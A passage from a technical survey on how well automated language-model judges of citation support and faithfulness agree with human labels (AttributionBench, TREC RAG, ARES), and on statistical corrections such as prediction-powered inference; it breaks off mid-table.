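Ru and colleagues collected human ratings for RAGChecker, but not of faithfulness. Ten annotators, seven of them in-house and three graduate students, compared 280 pairs of responses. Two annotators rated each pair for correctness, completeness and overall quality, on a five-point scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". Their ratings were the same or one step apart 91% of the time. This is a loose standard, since two people choosing at random would meet it 52% of the time.

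RAGChecker's overall score correlated at 0.62 with the overall human ratings, compared with 0.70 between the two annotators. This supports using the score to compare the general quality of answers. However, the annotators saw GPT-4's critiques of each response, based on the reference answer, which may have drawn their attention to the errors that language models detect.

Other toolkits' support scores correlated only weakly with human ratings of correctness on the same pairs. The correlation was 0.21 for TruLens groundedness and 0.08 for RAGAS faithfulness, both run with Llama 3 70B, and 0.09 for ARES, a toolkit with a similar faithfulness metric.

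These figures show that a support score is a poor substitute for a correctness score. They don't show that the tools are bad at judging support, since the annotators were rating something else. By RAGChecker's measure, each of the eight systems had an average faithfulness between 88% and 96%, so support probably differed too little within most pairs to explain which answer people preferred.

### Evidence from 2025

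Later researchers have reused these datasets to test new evaluators. *RAG-Zeval* (2025) takes its faithfulness test from WikiEval and its correctness test from the 280 RAGChecker pairs. In both tests, the evaluator picks the better of two answers, so a good result on either is weak evidence that it can label a single answer reliably.

Snowflake's benchmark is also an outside test of MLflow, and its results suggest that MLflow accepts too many unsupported claims. However, Snowflake was comparing MLflow with its own product, and it had tuned its own prompt but not MLflow's on data from the benchmark.

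*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a language-model judge from Vectara, whose hallucination detector was among the checkers tested on TRUE. FaithJudge draws on a pool of hallucinations labelled by people, and Vectara reports that these examples substantially improve the judge. TruLens's groundedness prompt contains no examples. When Snowflake used another tool to add some to its judges' prompts, the benefit did not seem to carry over to new inputs. The two results may differ because of how each team chose its examples. A developer with some labelled answers from their own system could try both kinds of prompt and keep the one whose scores agree better with the labels.

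## Tests of automated judges against human labels across datasets

Much of the evidence for automated judges comes from their developers, who tested them on the kind of text the judges were designed to assess. Since 2024, researchers have also tested many judges against shared collections of human labels. Accuracy varies greatly across datasets, and it isn't always clear that the human label is correct.

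### Seven sources of human labels

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), from the Ohio State group behind AttrScore, draws examples from seven datasets. Each example pairs a claim from a model's answer with the evidence for it. Because the datasets used different labels, the researchers reduced them to two, "attributable" for full support and "not attributable" for everything else, including partial support. They picked the examples so that each label makes up half of every test set.

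| Source | Test examples | Text to check | Who rated it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 612 | Answers by GPT-4 and Bing Chat | Specialists from 32 fields judged answers to their own questions for informativeness and attribution |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 600 | Answers from four AI search engines | Annotators judged whether the citations gave full, partial or no support |
| AttributedQA | 230 | Short answers by PaLM, rewritten as sentences | Five trained raters answered the two AIS questions, and the majority decided |
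| LFQA | 168 | Long answers to questions from ELI5, the Reddit forum | Annotators judged whether the documents supported the answer |
| BEGIN | 436 | Dialogue responses | Annotators judged responses against background knowledge |
| HAGRID | 1,088 | GPT-3.5 answers with evidence from Wikipedia | Annotators judged whether the answers were verifiable |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 162 | Sentences from New Bing | AttrScore's developers applied their three labels |

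AttributedQA is the most direct test of the original AIS protocol, because its labels are the AIS verdicts that Bohnet and colleagues collected. Li and colleagues write that the annotators for Stanford-GenSearch and HAGRID also followed AIS criteria, but don't describe a five-person vote for either dataset.

Even the AttributedQA data in AttributionBench differs slightly from the original. The human raters judged a short answer, such as "25 years old", alongside its question, while the automated judges see a full sentence that ChatGPT wrote from that answer. If ChatGPT changed the meaning, the human label may no longer fit the sentence.

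### One judge, strict here and lenient there

The table below shows three judges that were not trained on AttributionBench: Google's entailment checkpoint, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 version of AttrScore, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 that explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and on these balanced sets it is close to accuracy. The share of claims each judge accepts is calculated from the published error rates and should be 50%.

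| Source | Google checkpoint: macro-F1 | Accepts | AttrScore: macro-F1 | Accepts | GPT-4: macro-F1 | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 54.5 | 41% | 55.7 | 73% | 59.2 | 62% |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 68.5 | 51% | 64.6 | 71% | 71.7 | 61% |
| AttributedQA | 85.2 | 51% | 80.5 | 64% | 82.2 | 52% |
| LFQA | 80.4 | 33% | 71.4 | 65% | 80.2 | 60% |
| BEGIN | 86.4 | 46% | 78.9 | 65% | 77.5 | 65% |
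| HAGRID | 78.6 | 58% | 68.6 | 74% | 75.9 | 63% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 76.4 | 32% | 76.3 | 60% | 83.3 | 49% |

Bohnet and colleagues published a system-level correlation of 0.96 for AutoAIS but no figure for agreement on individual answers. AttributionBench provides an approximate one. The checkpoint matched the human label on 85% of the AttributedQA examples, a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, which is almost the same as the kappa between ALCE's recall check and its annotators. The checkpoint also produced about as many false positives as false negatives, which helps explain why its averages track the human ones so well on this task.

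No other model scored higher on AttributedQA, not even those that Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples from the same source. But the test set has only 230 examples, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better.

The checkpoint's errors do not balance out on other datasets. On LFQA, it rejected more than a third of the supported claims and accepted almost none of the unsupported ones, so it would report 33% support where humans found 50%. On HAGRID, it erred in the other direction and would report 58%. Someone comparing a system's scores on these two kinds of text could see a 25-point difference caused entirely by the judge.

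AttrScore was too lenient on all seven sources, and GPT-4 was too lenient on most of them. A consistent bias matters less when a developer compares two systems on the same questions, but the developer still can't treat the scores as the share of claims that people would accept.

Training on AttributionBench's about 13,000 examples helped most models. The best trained model averaged 78.5 on the four sources used for training, compared with 73.6 for the best model without this training. Scores on ExpertQA barely improved, and no model exceeded 62 on it.

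Li and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-3.5 and found that stricter wording mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Giving the model the question as well as the claim didn't help either. The model sometimes rejected a claim that the evidence supported because the claim didn't quite answer the question, a mistake AutoAIS can also make.

In about two thirds of the 321 GPT-3.5 errors examined, the model had missed or misread a detail, or failed to draw an inference that people would make easily. In one example, the evidence described a man as a party leader who fell out of favour with the regime, and GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that he had become a traitor.

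Another 27% of the errors came from differences in what the humans and the model could see. Annotators often had the whole web page open, while the model received only a short extract, which could leave out the supporting text. Part of the model's apparent error rate therefore comes from how researchers prepared the data.

### The 2026 audit

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, a June 2026 audit by researchers at Amazon Web Services, examines whether a developer can pick one judge and trust it on any dataset. It tests eight automatic scorers on 1,610 examples from the first four sources in AttributionBench. For HAGRID, it uses 2,150 examples from the original dataset.

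The scorers include *roberta-large-mnli*, a standard entailment model that is much smaller than Google's checkpoint and was trained differently, and another entailment model trained on FEVER. They also include MiniCheck, which was built to check claims against documents, and BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts rather than entailment. BERTScore does this by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect the meaning of each text's words in context.

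The table gives ROC AUC, where 0.5 is what random guessing would get. The last column shows results for Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, which scored only about 100 examples per source.

| Source | Word overlap | BERTScore | Standard entailment model | FEVER-trained entailment model | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
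| LFQA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| HAGRID | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | not tested |

The standard entailment model is the best of the eight automatic scorers on AttributedQA but barely better than guessing on LFQA, where BERTScore performs best. LFQA being harder doesn't fully explain this, because in 23 of the 28 pairs of scorers, the one that did better on AttributedQA did worse on LFQA.

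Long answers alone can't explain the collapse, because HAGRID's claims are about as long as LFQA's and the same model ranks first on that dataset. Long evidence is a more plausible cause, since an entailment model may struggle to combine facts from many sentences. By the audit's count, LFQA's evidence averages 321 words and AttributedQA's 103. But letting the model read twice as much text made no difference, and within LFQA it did only slightly worse on long evidence than on short. The lengths are also uncertain, because Li and colleagues report almost the same average, about 140, for both datasets.

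Google's checkpoint still reached a macro-F1 of 80.4 on LFQA in the 2024 tests. Most of its errors were rejections of supported claims, which a lower cutoff might reduce. The FEVER-trained model and MiniCheck also did much better than the standard entailment model, so the failure is specific to that model rather than to entailment checking in general.

BERTScore scored highest on LFQA, but its lead over MiniCheck is small enough to be due to chance, since LFQA has only 168 examples. BERTScore also measures how similar an answer is to its source, not whether the source supports it. If an answer gives Harrison's age as 26 and the source gives 25, the similarity score will be high because the two sentences are nearly identical. BERTScore may do well on LFQA because unsupported sentences there tend to stray from the documents' wording, which a developer can't count on elsewhere.

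MiniCheck is the most consistent of the eight judges. It did not come first on any of AttributionBench's four sources, but it scored within 0.06 of the best judge on each. The audit repeats the comparison on eight other datasets from LLM-AggreFact, with 7,336 examples, and MiniCheck came first on four of them. Its developers also compiled LLM-AggreFact, which may have given it a slight advantage. On the same eight datasets, the standard entailment model's scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.95.

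Choosing a scorer by its average performance on other datasets worked badly. The researchers picked the scorer with the best average on three AttributionBench sources, then used it on the fourth. On average, it scored 0.17 below the best scorer for the fourth source. When they held out AttributedQA, for instance, this rule chose BERTScore, which scored 0.69, while the standard entailment model would have scored 0.90. They recommend labelling a sample of the target text by hand and comparing the candidate scorers on it.

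All eight scorers did poorly on ExpertQA. The best, an embedding similarity score not shown in the table, reached 0.62. The labels may be close to random, or the experts may know things the evidence doesn't state. Opus 4.8's score of 0.73 makes the first explanation less likely, since no judge can consistently beat chance on random labels.

The audit compares judges on individual claims. It doesn't test whether the choice of judge would change the ranking of question-answering systems.

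### When two models agree

The scores in the Opus column come from asking the model for a number between 0 and 1 with no explanation. The model's ROC AUC was above chance on all four sources but ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, and the best automatic scorer had a higher ROC AUC on two of them.

Of the 480 examples, 72 (15%) produced no usable score. The saved results don't show whether the model refused, ran out of space or hit a technical error. If these were mostly hard cases, leaving them out would make the judge look better than it is. Giving each of them a neutral 0.5 lowers the four results by only 0.02 or 0.03, but the real scores could have been worse than neutral. On the other hand, the researchers cut the evidence to 1,500 characters, so Opus probably missed some of the support in LFQA's long documents.

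In a separate test, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 examples as attributable or not. The kappa between the two models was 0.83, but their kappa with the human labels was only about 0.47. Opus 4.8's accuracy was 93% on AttributedQA and 58% on ExpertQA, while GPT-5.4's was 88% and 63%. On Stanford-GenSearch, the kappa between the models was 0.90, but they still diverged from the human labels.

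The two models come from different companies but tend to disagree with the human labels on the same examples, so their agreement with each other shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation. If the human labels in this sample are evenly split, as they are in AttributionBench as a whole, a kappa of 0.47 means that each model matches the human label on about 74% of examples. If the models' disagreements with the human labels were unrelated, both would disagree with the same label on about 7% of examples. Their rate of agreement with each other implies that both did so on about 22%.

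The models may share a tendency from similar training, such as accepting plausible inferences. Or the human labels may be wrong and both models right. A third model would probably agree with the first two in either case, so telling these explanations apart requires a better human judgment, made by someone who hasn't seen the models' verdicts.

Two model judges can agree with a person slightly more than with each other. In *AuthTrace* (2026), two judges scored answers from 0 to 3. Their scores correlated with one human annotator's at 0.78 and 0.76, and with each other's at 0.74. The judges were grading answers, not checking whether sources supported them, and a single annotator is a weak reference. Still, the result shows that developers need to measure how much two judges' errors overlap on the task they will be used for.

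### Human and model assessors at TREC

In a larger comparison, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organizes the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The comparison used answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. The systems had to cite web passages for their sentences.

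The assessor and GPT-4o each graded every sentence against its first cited passage as "full support", "partial support" or "no support". GPT-4o's prompt suggests asking whether it would be accurate to say "according to the citation" before the statement, which is nearly the AIS test. Unlike AIS, the scoring gives half credit for partial support, so the second sentence of the Harrison answer, with the right release date and the wrong age, would earn 0.5. The scale has no grade for contradiction. Because the assessor and GPT-4o checked only the first citation, a sentence can lose credit when its support is spread over two passages.

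For 22 questions, the assessors graded 6,742 sentences from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's grade first and could change it, producing 4,165 grades. The yes/no figures below count "partial" as "no support", as AIS would. Both these figures and the kappas are derived from the published counts and percentages.

| | From scratch | After seeing GPT-4o's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade out of three | 56% | 72% |
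| Cohen's kappa, three grades | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Same verdict, full support or not | 74% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa, yes/no | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The right-hand column is weak evidence that the model is accurate. An assessor who is unsure has little reason to overrule a grade already on the screen, so some of the extra agreement probably comes from the model's influence on the assessor. The two conditions also used different questions. The from-scratch figures are better for comparison with other studies. Their yes/no kappa of 0.47 is about the same as the 2026 audit found for newer models on different data.

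GPT-4o graded more leniently than the assessors. It labeled 18% of the sentences graded from scratch as "no support", compared with 35% for the assessors, and often chose "partial support" instead.

The assessors and GPT-4o agreed much more on system rankings than on individual grades. Thakur and colleagues report a Kendall's tau above 0.79 between the two sets of system scores. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about one pair in ten was reversed. Some reversals were near the top of the rankings. The assessors scored two systems from one team at 0.777 and 0.709, whereas GPT-4o scored them at 0.846 and 0.861.

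The largest gap between the human and GPT-4o rankings probably has another cause. The assessors ranked one system last, while GPT-4o ranked it 19th. In the published tables, that system's answers average 1.7 sentences in the human results and 14 in the automatic ones, so the two scores can't cover the same text.

The next year's track kept both kinds of assessor and the same three grades, but replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Anyone can download GPT-OSS 120B, so other groups can repeat the automatic grading without depending on a commercial service that may change.

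### Judging the disagreements again

Thakur and colleagues then had another person grade, from scratch, 537 random cases in which GPT-4o and the NIST assessor had disagreed. Where the assessor had also graded from scratch, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31%. In the other condition, the figures were 52% and 37%.

The assessors made some obvious errors. For example, one passage says that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, but the assessor graded a sentence saying the same thing as "no support". Thakur and colleagues think that assessors sometimes overlooked text in the middle or at the end of a passage, or relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing, or missing information at the end of a sentence.

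Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors, but the re-grading shows only that the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o more than with the assessors, with a kappa below 0.3 in both conditions. On the disputed cases, the independent judge chose "full support" half the time and GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time, while the assessors' most common grade was "no support". The independent judge was one person, who may simply have been more lenient than the assessors.

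Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, graded the same cases and agreed with GPT-4o even more closely, with a kappa of 0.60 on the cases originally graded from scratch. This adds little evidence that GPT-4o's grades were correct, because models can agree closely for reasons other than accuracy.

Like the rechecks of TRUE's labels, the re-grading covered only disagreements, but it still gives a rough upper limit on human agreement. If the independent judge had endorsed every grade that GPT-4o and the assessor shared, the judge would have matched GPT-4o on about 78% of all the from-scratch sentences and the assessor on about 70%. The true figures are probably lower, because the judge would have disagreed with some of the shared grades.

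### Human error as a ceiling

Wrong human labels, like those found in TRUE, make a good judge look worse than it is. Let a be the judge's true accuracy on a yes/no question and e the share of wrong labels. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 10% of the labels wrong, a judge that is right 85% of the time appears to be right only 78% of the time.

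Correcting for errors in the human labels raises the models' estimated accuracy only modestly. In the 2026 audit, each frontier model matched the human labels on about 74% of examples. If 10% of those labels are wrong, the models' true accuracy would be about 79%. Human error could explain all of the disagreement only if about 26% of the labels were wrong. Rechecks of four TRUE datasets found error rates from 6% to 21%, so a 26% rate would be unusual.

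Human and model errors may also be correlated. If people and models find the same sentences difficult, they will share some wrong answers, and the observed agreement will overstate the judge's accuracy.

Reviewers who recheck a human label can wrongly side with the automated judge. Li and colleagues attributed 11% of GPT-3.5's errors to problems with the human label. Their example is the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". The annotator accepted the claim, but GPT-3.5 rejected it, and Li and colleagues thought the extract couldn't support it. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the annotator was right, as long as "the finals" means the World Cup.

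A fairer standard is whether an automated judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Few studies measure both kinds of agreement on the same text.

| Task | Judge and humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers in AttributedQA, Google's checkpoint | 85% | 88% to 92%, for AIS raters on other texts |
| Facts in ChatGPT's biographies, the original FActScore judge with retrieval | about 85% | 90% |
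| 200 claims from the FActScore data, gpt-5-nano | 77% | 73% |
| TREC 2024, three grades, GPT-4o | 56% | at most about 70% |

The judge scores below the human figure in three of the four rows. The exception is gpt-5-nano, which was compared against a low human figure.

A judge that beats the human agreement figure may still be less accurate than a person. Take again five independent raters who are each right 85% of the time and whose majority is right about 97% of the time. Any two of them will agree on about 75% of items. A judge that is right only 80% of the time will match the majority on about 78%, so it appears to outdo the humans although it is less accurate than any of them. It scores higher because it is compared with the majority label, while each rater is compared with another individual, who is wrong more often. A fair comparison would measure both the judge and a single rater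 against the majority vote of the *other* raters.

Breaking the task into smaller pieces can make people and automated judges agree more often. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing any model's verdict or the original label. Verdicts from Qwen3-32B, an open model, differed from the annotator's labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. That is close to the rate at which pairs of AIS raters disagreed, although the texts are different. Verdicts from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B differed on up to 29%.

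### Same ability, different cutoffs

Some disagreements between judges arise because they differ in how much support they require for a citation. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five judges on answers that AI systems had written from scientific papers. The judges rated from about 3% to about 18% of citations as unsupported. On the same answers, the strictest judge's share was three to six times the most lenient judge's.

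They also tested the judges on 208 claims from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with human labels.

| Judge | Supported claims it accepts | Unsupported claims it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, 3 billion parameters | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o have similar ROC AUCs (0.88, 0.90 and 0.87), so they rank supported claims above unsupported ones about equally well. AttrScore and DeBERTa look like opposites here, but much of the difference in the three judges' verdicts comes from the cutoff, which a developer can change.

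The cutoff doesn't explain everything. Goo and colleagues compared the verdicts of these three judges in pairs on 300 sentences from the AI systems' answers. Agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on which citations were good, but only 0.27 to 0.30 on which to flag as bad. If two judges each flag 10 citations, agreement of 0.30 means they flagged three of the same ones.

Raw agreement would hide this problem, because two judges that each flag 10 of 100 citations, with only three in common, still agree on 86.

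The SciFact results also show how poorly a judge's error rate on one dataset predicts its error rate on another. DeBERTa rejected 75% of the supported claims in SciFact. At that rate, it would have flagged most of the citations in the AI systems' answers, but it flagged no more than about 18%. Goo and colleagues attribute much of that 18% to false rejections, which is plausible, but the SciFact figures don't show how much. Measuring that would require human labels for a sample of those answers.

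## Correcting an automated score with a small human-labelled sample

An evaluator can use an automated judge that is too strict or too lenient if people label a random sample of the same answers. The evaluator measures how far the judge's average on that sample is from the human average, and adjusts the overall score accordingly.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a general method for combining a few real measurements with many machine predictions. For an average, prediction-powered inference (PPI) comes down to one line:

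corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers

Labels and verdicts are 1 for "supported" and 0 for "not supported". The method requires no assumptions about how the judge works or why it errs.

Suppose a judge accepts 78% of 5,000 answers from one system. Human raters label another 200 answers drawn at random from the same system, and the judge rates those too.

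| | Humans accept | Humans reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The judge accepted 16 more answers than the humans did, or 8% of the sample, so the corrected score is 78% − 8% = 70%. The human labels alone give 72%. The formula lowers that figure by two points because the judge accepted 80% of the labelled answers but only 78% of the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier.

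The squared standard error has one part for each set of answers:

SE² = p(1 − p)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

Here p is the judge's acceptance rate on the N unlabelled answers, and n is the number of labelled ones. The first part is 0.78 × 0.22 / 5,000, or about 0.00003. The second is 0.1136 / 200, or about 0.00057. The standard error is therefore about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the 200 human labels alone. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample, so running the judge on another 5,000 answers would hardly reduce it.

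PPI gains precision here because the judge and the humans agree on 176 of the 200 answers, so the difference between them varies less than the labels themselves. With a poor judge it can vary more, and the correction is then less precise than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected score = human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled ones)

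A λ of 1 gives the basic formula, and a λ of 0 uses only the human labels. The data determine the best value, which is about 0.75 in this example. With that value, the estimate is 70.5%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

An older method comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of supported answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of unsupported answers it rejects). If p is again the judge's acceptance rate, then

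corrected score = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 140/144, or 97.2%, and specificity is 36/56, or 64.3%. The corrected score is 0.423/0.615, or about 69%.

| Method | Estimated share supported | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 78% | 0.6 points, ignoring the judge's bias |
| 200 human labels alone | 72% | 3.2 points |
| Basic PPI | 70% | 2.5 points |
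| PPI with a tuned weight | 70.5% | 2.3 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 69% | 3.7 points |

The last standard error comes from a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It is larger than the standard error from the human labels alone, so an evaluator with these 200 labels would do better to discard the judge than to use it this way. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that basic PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples when the labelled answers are chosen at random from the full set.

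Unlike PPI, Rogan-Gladen doesn't need the labelled answers to be such a sample. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same on labelled and unlabelled answers, whereas Rogan-Gladen assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same. The share of supported answers can differ between the two sets.

Suppose an evaluator labels a sample of 100 supported and 100 unsupported answers to learn more about the judge's mistakes. With the same error rates, the judge would accept about 97 of the supported answers and 36 of the unsupported ones, a total of 133, while the human labellers would accept 100. PPI would subtract the difference, 16.5 percentage points, and report 61.5%, which is much too low. Rogan-Gladen would still give about 69%.

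But the Rogan-Gladen assumption can fail too. A judge may always detect an invented album but seldom detect that George Harrison's age is off by a year. If a new system makes mostly arithmetic mistakes, the judge's specificity will be lower than it was on the labelled answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption. It used 164 labelled pairs to estimate how well GPT-5.4 recognizes similar points from different reviewers, then corrected the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption of constant sensitivity and specificity as a limitation.

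### How ARES builds and corrects its judges

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, built PPI into a toolkit for retrieval-augmented generation. The team, from Stanford, Databricks and the University of California, Berkeley, wanted judges adapted to each developer's documents. A developer supplies passages from the relevant subject area, at least five example questions with answers, and about 150 or more human-labelled examples. ARES then works in three stages:

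1. A language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, writes questions and answers from the passages. ARES discards any question that doesn't retrieve its own passage. For unfaithful answers, it takes answers that belong to other passages or has the model write contradictory ones.
2. These examples train three small DeBERTa judges, one each for the relevance of the passage, the faithfulness of the answer to the passage, and the relevance of the answer to the question.
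3. The judges rate a system's output, and PPI corrects their averages with the human labels and supplies a confidence interval.

ARES also uses the human labels to decide when to stop training the judges, so the judges may fit those examples slightly better than new ones. If they do, the correction will understate the judges' errors.

### What the ARES tests found

In the main test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues made nine mock systems from each of six datasets, with the share of correct examples rising from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. They then checked whether ARES ranked the nine in the right order. With 300 labels, ARES had an average Kendall's tau of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the judges without PPI. Human labels alone scored 0.83, with 150 examples labelled from each mock system, or 1,350 in all.

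The 78% saving in labels implies that the nine systems shared one set of 300 labels. But if PPI subtracts the same amount from every system's score, it can't change their ranking, so the basic formula doesn't explain why the ranking improved.

ARES also ranked ten real systems on three datasets, with an average tau above 0.9 for both passage relevance and answer relevance. Its intervals were six to seven points wide on average and contained the true score more than 95% of the time. But neither test measured faithfulness, because the datasets had no human-labelled hallucinations.

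For faithfulness, Saad-Falcon and colleagues turned to the AIS ratings collected by Rashkin and colleagues.

| | *Wizard of Wikipedia* | CNN/DM summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share attributable, according to ARES | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Share attributable, according to human raters | 45.8% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy of the ARES judge | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| Examples evaluated | 707 | 510 |
| Human labels used by ARES | 200 | 200 |

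The estimates are within 2.5 points of the human figures, but this is weak evidence for the claim by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that ARES can reliably tell faithful answers from hallucinated ones. A random sample of 200 human labels would by itself have a standard error of about 3.5 points on the first dataset and 2.5 on the second, so an evaluator could expect errors of this size without any judge. The judge was also poor at telling faithful and hallucinated answers apart. On the summaries, accepting every answer would have been right 85.9% of the time, slightly more often than the judge was.

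In the mock tests, ARES ranked systems more accurately when it had more labels. When ranking them by the relevance of their passages on Natural Questions, it had a tau of 0.44 with 100 labels, 0.72 with 150 and 1.0 with 400. The researchers recommend at least 150.

The ARES paper also tested judges on datasets they hadn't been trained on. Moving between Natural Questions and FEVER cut the judge's accuracy on answer relevance to 28% in one direction and 23% in the other, though tau stayed at 0.89 and 0.83. ARES failed under larger changes. A judge trained on English questions from Natural Questions had a tau of 0.33 on other languages, which means it put about a third of all pairs of systems in the wrong order. Its tau was 0.28 on computer code and 0.38 on extracting items such as the names of entities.

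### How many labels to collect

PPI saves labels only to the extent that the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a planning formula. Let R² be the squared correlation between judge and human labels, N the number of answers the judge rates, and n* the number of labels an evaluator would need without a judge. Rearranged, the formula for the number needed with one is

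n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

With an R² of 0.70 and 2,000 answers rated by the judge, 65 human labels are as informative as 200 would be without the judge. Having the judge rate more answers can't reduce the number of human labels needed below n* × (1 − R²), where n* is the number needed without the judge. Here, that minimum is 200 × 0.30 = 60.

An R² of 0.70 is optimistic for judging attribution. In the worked example above it is about 0.48, so matching the precision of 200 human labels would take about 107. The tests across datasets give similar or lower values. On balanced data, if a judge accepts about half the claims, its correlation with the human labels is roughly equal to Cohen's kappa, so R² is roughly kappa squared. Google's entailment checkpoint had a kappa of 0.70 on AttributedQA, which gives an R² of 0.49 and a minimum of 102 labels instead of 200. For the two frontier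 models in the 2026 audit, with a kappa of about 0.47, the minimum would be about 156.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that R² is at most 0.5 when a judge's rate of agreement with the true labels is no higher than the evaluated system's own score. No unbiased correction based on a random sample can then save more than half the labels. A system with 90% of its answers supported and a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time would meet this condition, and more evaluations will meet it as systems get better at citing. In the paper's experiments, the saving exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one.

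Evaluators can reduce labelling somewhat further by choosing which answers to label. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) sort answers into ten groups by the judge's score, correct each group separately, and label more answers in groups where the scores seem less certain. The Google DeepMind team tested this on the human ratings that Bohnet and colleagues had collected for their best retrieve-then-answer system, with an 11-billion-parameter T5 entailment model as the judge. Tuned PPI made the confidence interval up to about 20% narrower than using human labels alone, and the grouped version made it up to about 30% narrower. A 30% reduction has about the same effect as doubling the number of labels. On ratings of whether summaries were attributable to their sources, 300 labels with the grouped method were about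 as good as 600 without a judge.

These intervals are guaranteed only for large samples. With a few dozen labels, they may miss the true score more often than they should.

Even a modest reduction in human labelling can be worthwhile. At the pace of the original AIS raters, 200 majority labels would take about 20 hours of work for conversational answers and about 73 hours for summaries.

### Errors that remain after correction

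Neither method corrects individual verdicts. In the worked example, the judge accepted 3,900 of the 5,000 answers. In the labelled sample, 20 of its 160 acceptances were wrong, so about 490 of the 3,900 are probably wrong too, but the correction doesn't identify which ones.

The human labels also need to be accurate. If raters accept unsupported answers so often that their average is five points too high, the corrected score will also be five points too high, and more labels from the same raters won't help. Using labels from a stronger model instead has the same drawback, because the correction then ties the score to that model's labels. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave ARES 500 labels from GPT-4 instead of human ones, tau fell in most settings, by 0.05 to 0.30 according to the paper.

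How the evaluator picks the sample matters just as much. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing instruction improves a system. The judge is biased towards long answers, so it scores the plain ones, which are shorter, too low. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can correct for this even if the student never discovers the cause, but only if the student chooses the answers to label at random. If the student labelled only the long ones, the sample would misrepresent the judge's error.

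Finally, a new system needs new human labels to re-measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, even though the Rogan-Gladen correction allows the share of correct answers to change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether these measurements can be reused across systems by having Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

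| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
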